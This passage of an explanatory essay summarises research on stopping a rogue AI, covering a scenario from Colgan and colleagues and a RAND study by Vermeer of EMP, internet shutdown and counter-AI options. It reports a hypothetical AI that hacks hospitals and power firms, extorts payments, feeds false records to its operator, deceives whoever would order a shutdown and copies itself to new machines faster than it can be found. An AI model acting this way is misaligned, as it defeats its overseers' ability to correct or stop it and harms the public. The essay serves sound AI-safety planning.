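If nobody can stop the software, people can try to shut down the building where it runs. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized company that licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives false records to the company running it, which therefore sees nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted version.

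The owner of the data centre could turn the machines off, which would usually be the best answer. But the owner might be unreachable, or might be unwilling because other customers could sue if their work stopped. A court could order the owner to act, but that would take time. Network companies could disconnect the site, but they would have to cut every connection, and several firms might be involved. As a last resort, the electricity company could cut the supply.

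Even cutting off grid power might not work quickly. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. Backup power only delays a shutdown, unless someone keeps delivering fuel for the generators. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power quickly, and that the realistic route is through the courts.

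They add that people might quickly ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were in danger. Unclear authority therefore matters most in less extreme cases, when an AI is doing serious harm but officials still worry about being sued. Shutdown may also work best in these cases, because the AI is in one known place and has had little time to spread.

Two of their other points are less comforting. A capable AI would try to cause the things that can go wrong, for example by deceiving the person who would give the order, so they can't be treated as independent accidents. And cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up on new machines faster than people can find it and get an order carried out. Each shutdown would then cut off service to innocent customers while the AI kept running elsewhere.

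### A system spread around the world

The most detailed public study of the worldwide case is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND. Vermeer supposes that an AI has spread, or is likely to spread, across the globe, poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and might be able to keep running without people to maintain its machines. He considers only methods that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself.

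These conditions leave out most of what people would try first, including local measures (such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres) and attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. Vermeer excludes these deliberately and says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His paper therefore shows only that three drastic ways of stopping a worldwide AI look poor, not that people would be unable to stop one.

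**Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear weapons that explode in space produce a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would have a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. He lists four things that would all have to be true for this to make sense:

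- The pulse damages enough of the equipment that the AI needs. This is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse and nobody can measure the effect without trying it.
- There are enough suitable weapons, and ways of delivering them.
- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

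Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would be met, especially for a worldwide attack. The third looks unlikely to be met even without the risk of war, because large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings, while the electricity grid that hospitals and water systems rely on is badly exposed. If the authorities knew where the AI was, they could cut the power there and avoid most of this damage.

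**Shutting down the internet** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,000 exchange points, where separate networks connect, and another of more than 1,500. As of early 2025, more than 600 submarine cables were in use or planned. Satellites and companies' private connections add more routes.

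Vermeer concludes that it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. Partial shutdowns are more feasible, but they would need the cooperation of many organisations, some outside the United States, and a capable AI might find ways to keep communicating. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, payments, emergency services and much else would be badly disrupted.

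**AI against AI.** Vermeer discusses two kinds of software, neither of which exists, that would spread from machine to machine. One would use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it, and the other would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. To beat a capable opponent, the second kind might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too. Its large advantage would be that its makers could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take machines from owners trying to keep it out. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two methods, but highly speculative.

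He concludes that the existing technical tools may well not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He thinks countries and companies would do better if they planned together beforehand, since this would let them act locally and quickly. He also concludes that preventing such an AI is all the more important because there may be no good remedy. Players in the RAND exercises similarly thought that an effective response to such a widespread AI might be nearly impossible, although the organisers had written the scenario so that the AI had already spread widely.

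Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary and does not estimate how likely his starting point is. If the AI still needed people to maintain its machines, as any AI would today, humans would have a better chance of stopping it, because those workers could quit once they knew what it was.

Even a strong AI that had spread worldwide could run only where there were enough suitable chips, not on every phone and office computer. The owners of those machines could in principle turn them off, inspect them and restart them from clean copies, much as banks plan to do after an attack. This would be extremely expensive and would require rival governments to believe each other. If even one country refused, the AI might still have somewhere to run. Even if every country took part, the AI's parameters could remain on ordinary disks, so the owners of large computers would have to keep checking what was running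 on them for years.
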